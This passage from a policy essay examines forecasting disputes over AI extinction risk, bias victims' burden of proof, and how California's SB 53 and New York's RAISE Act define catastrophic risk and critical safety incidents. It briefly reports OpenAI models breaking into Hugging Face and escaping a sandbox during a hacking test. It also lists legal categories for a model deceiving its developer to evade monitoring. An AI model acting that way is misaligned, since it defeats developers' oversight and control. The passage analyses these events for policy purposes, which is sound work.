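They argue that a good track record can't justify these numbers, because it doesn't reveal who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts except that they never go below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, even with a scoring rule that severely punishes overconfidence.

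That number is so large because only 1% of the imagined events are rare enough for the two forecasters to disagree about. A test of only rare events would expose the exaggeration much sooner. If someone gave each of 1,000 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and those forecasts were right, the odds against none of them happening would be about 23,000 to 1. Kapoor and Narayanan's other objection, that skill at forecasting floods and coups may not carry over to AI, is stronger.

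Kapoor and Narayanan conclude in their essay that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and shouldn't restrict AI development. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Kapoor and Narayanan can't be confident in their claim that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk", and governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high.

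The reader is right about that claim. But Kapoor and Narayanan also argue for treating the two sides differently because people who want the state to limit freedom must justify it to those who disagree. This is a judgement about which mistake is worse, and Rudner said nobody can avoid making such judgements. It is a strong argument against a ban on publishing AI models, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report accidents.

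Governments can often act without settling the probability. Suppose a reporting rule is worthwhile if the chance of extinction by 2100 is above 0.001%, and a long halt in development is worthwhile only above 2%. The tournament's median superforecaster (0.38%) and median AI expert (3%) would both support the reporting rule and would disagree only about the halt.

### Missing data and irreversible outcomes

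Victims would struggle to meet the common standard. A woman who suspects that a hiring tool rejected her because of her sex can't see how it scored the men. Only the employer or the software company can supply the population, the size and the comparison, and both have reasons not to look. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help an opponent win in court.

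Counting the missing figures against her would be unfair. Under a fairer rule, she would provide one documented case and a plausible cause, and the company would then have to produce its records. If the company refused, a regulator could treat the refusal as evidence of bias, but only weak evidence, because cautious lawyers advise innocent companies to stay silent too.

AI ethics researchers could also object to what official reviews cover. The 2025 edition of the international safety report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, where scientific understanding is weakest, and left the broader harms to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. This division of labour is sensible if the other bodies get similar attention. Otherwise, ministers will hear less about some of the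 best-documented harms because the evidence for them is already good.

People who fear a catastrophe have a different objection. If we wait to see whether an irreversible outcome such as human extinction happens, we can't learn from the mistake. But the standard doesn't require waiting. A government can act on a forecast before it is resolved if the forecast probability is high enough for the proposed action. Irreversibility also matters when choosing the response. A six-month pause can end if it turns out to be unnecessary, but government control over all advanced computing may be hard to reverse. Such control therefore needs better evidence than a pause, even if both respond to the same danger.

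### How reporting laws create verdicts

California and New York have written a middle-sized kind of catastrophe into law. California's SB 53, in the text from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most powerful AI models will contribute materially to a large disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

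- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, as New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. Its reporting rules, set out in New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), are faster than California's:

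| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time limit for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Time limit if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 |

This disaster is far larger than a wrongful arrest and far smaller than extinction, so survivors could count the victims. The exact size is a political choice, and an earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Under a rule about marginal risk, the definition also excludes dangers from information that is publicly available in much the same form, unless the source is another model of this general kind. A company therefore can't excuse its model on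 the grounds that a rival's model provides the same information.

The definition gives an outcome and a size but not the probability that the common standard requires. It leaves open whether a 1% chance of 51 deaths is "material", so companies and officials will have to argue about that.

SB 53 does make some disputes easier to settle. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a court could test the claim that a company ignores its own safety rules. In February 2026 a watchdog group said OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a new model, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The two sides could at least argue about the same documents. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can be penalized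 for unjustified reassurance.

The first big test showed how much depends on the definitions. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, yet SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report it, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the exclusion applies to only one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident:

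- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce such behaviour

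The first three categories require actual harm, and nobody reported any deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses from the break-in. According to another California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". As a result, the law can leave out the near misses that would be most useful as early indicators.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, thinks the state made a mistake. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the law's yearly review covers only which models and developers count as frontier ones, so the legislature would have to act again to change what counts as an incident. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California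 to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself has asked the state to expand the law's safeguards. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Outsiders will still find it hard to use the reports to score anyone's forecasts. Both states exempt individual reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals. Like the entries in an incident database, these totals can't be turned into a rate without a count of uses or tests, which neither law's incident form includes. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials are required to read only the reports from developers.

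Neither definition covers most of the harms that AI ethics researchers study. If a medical chatbot's bad advice killed 60 patients in 60 hospitals, the deaths would count as 60 separate incidents, and bad advice isn't one of the three listed kinds of conduct. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected a million applicants would also fall outside both definitions. A comparable law for diffuse harms would need to require reporting of totals instead of single events, for example by making employers report how many qualified applicants from each group their software turned down.
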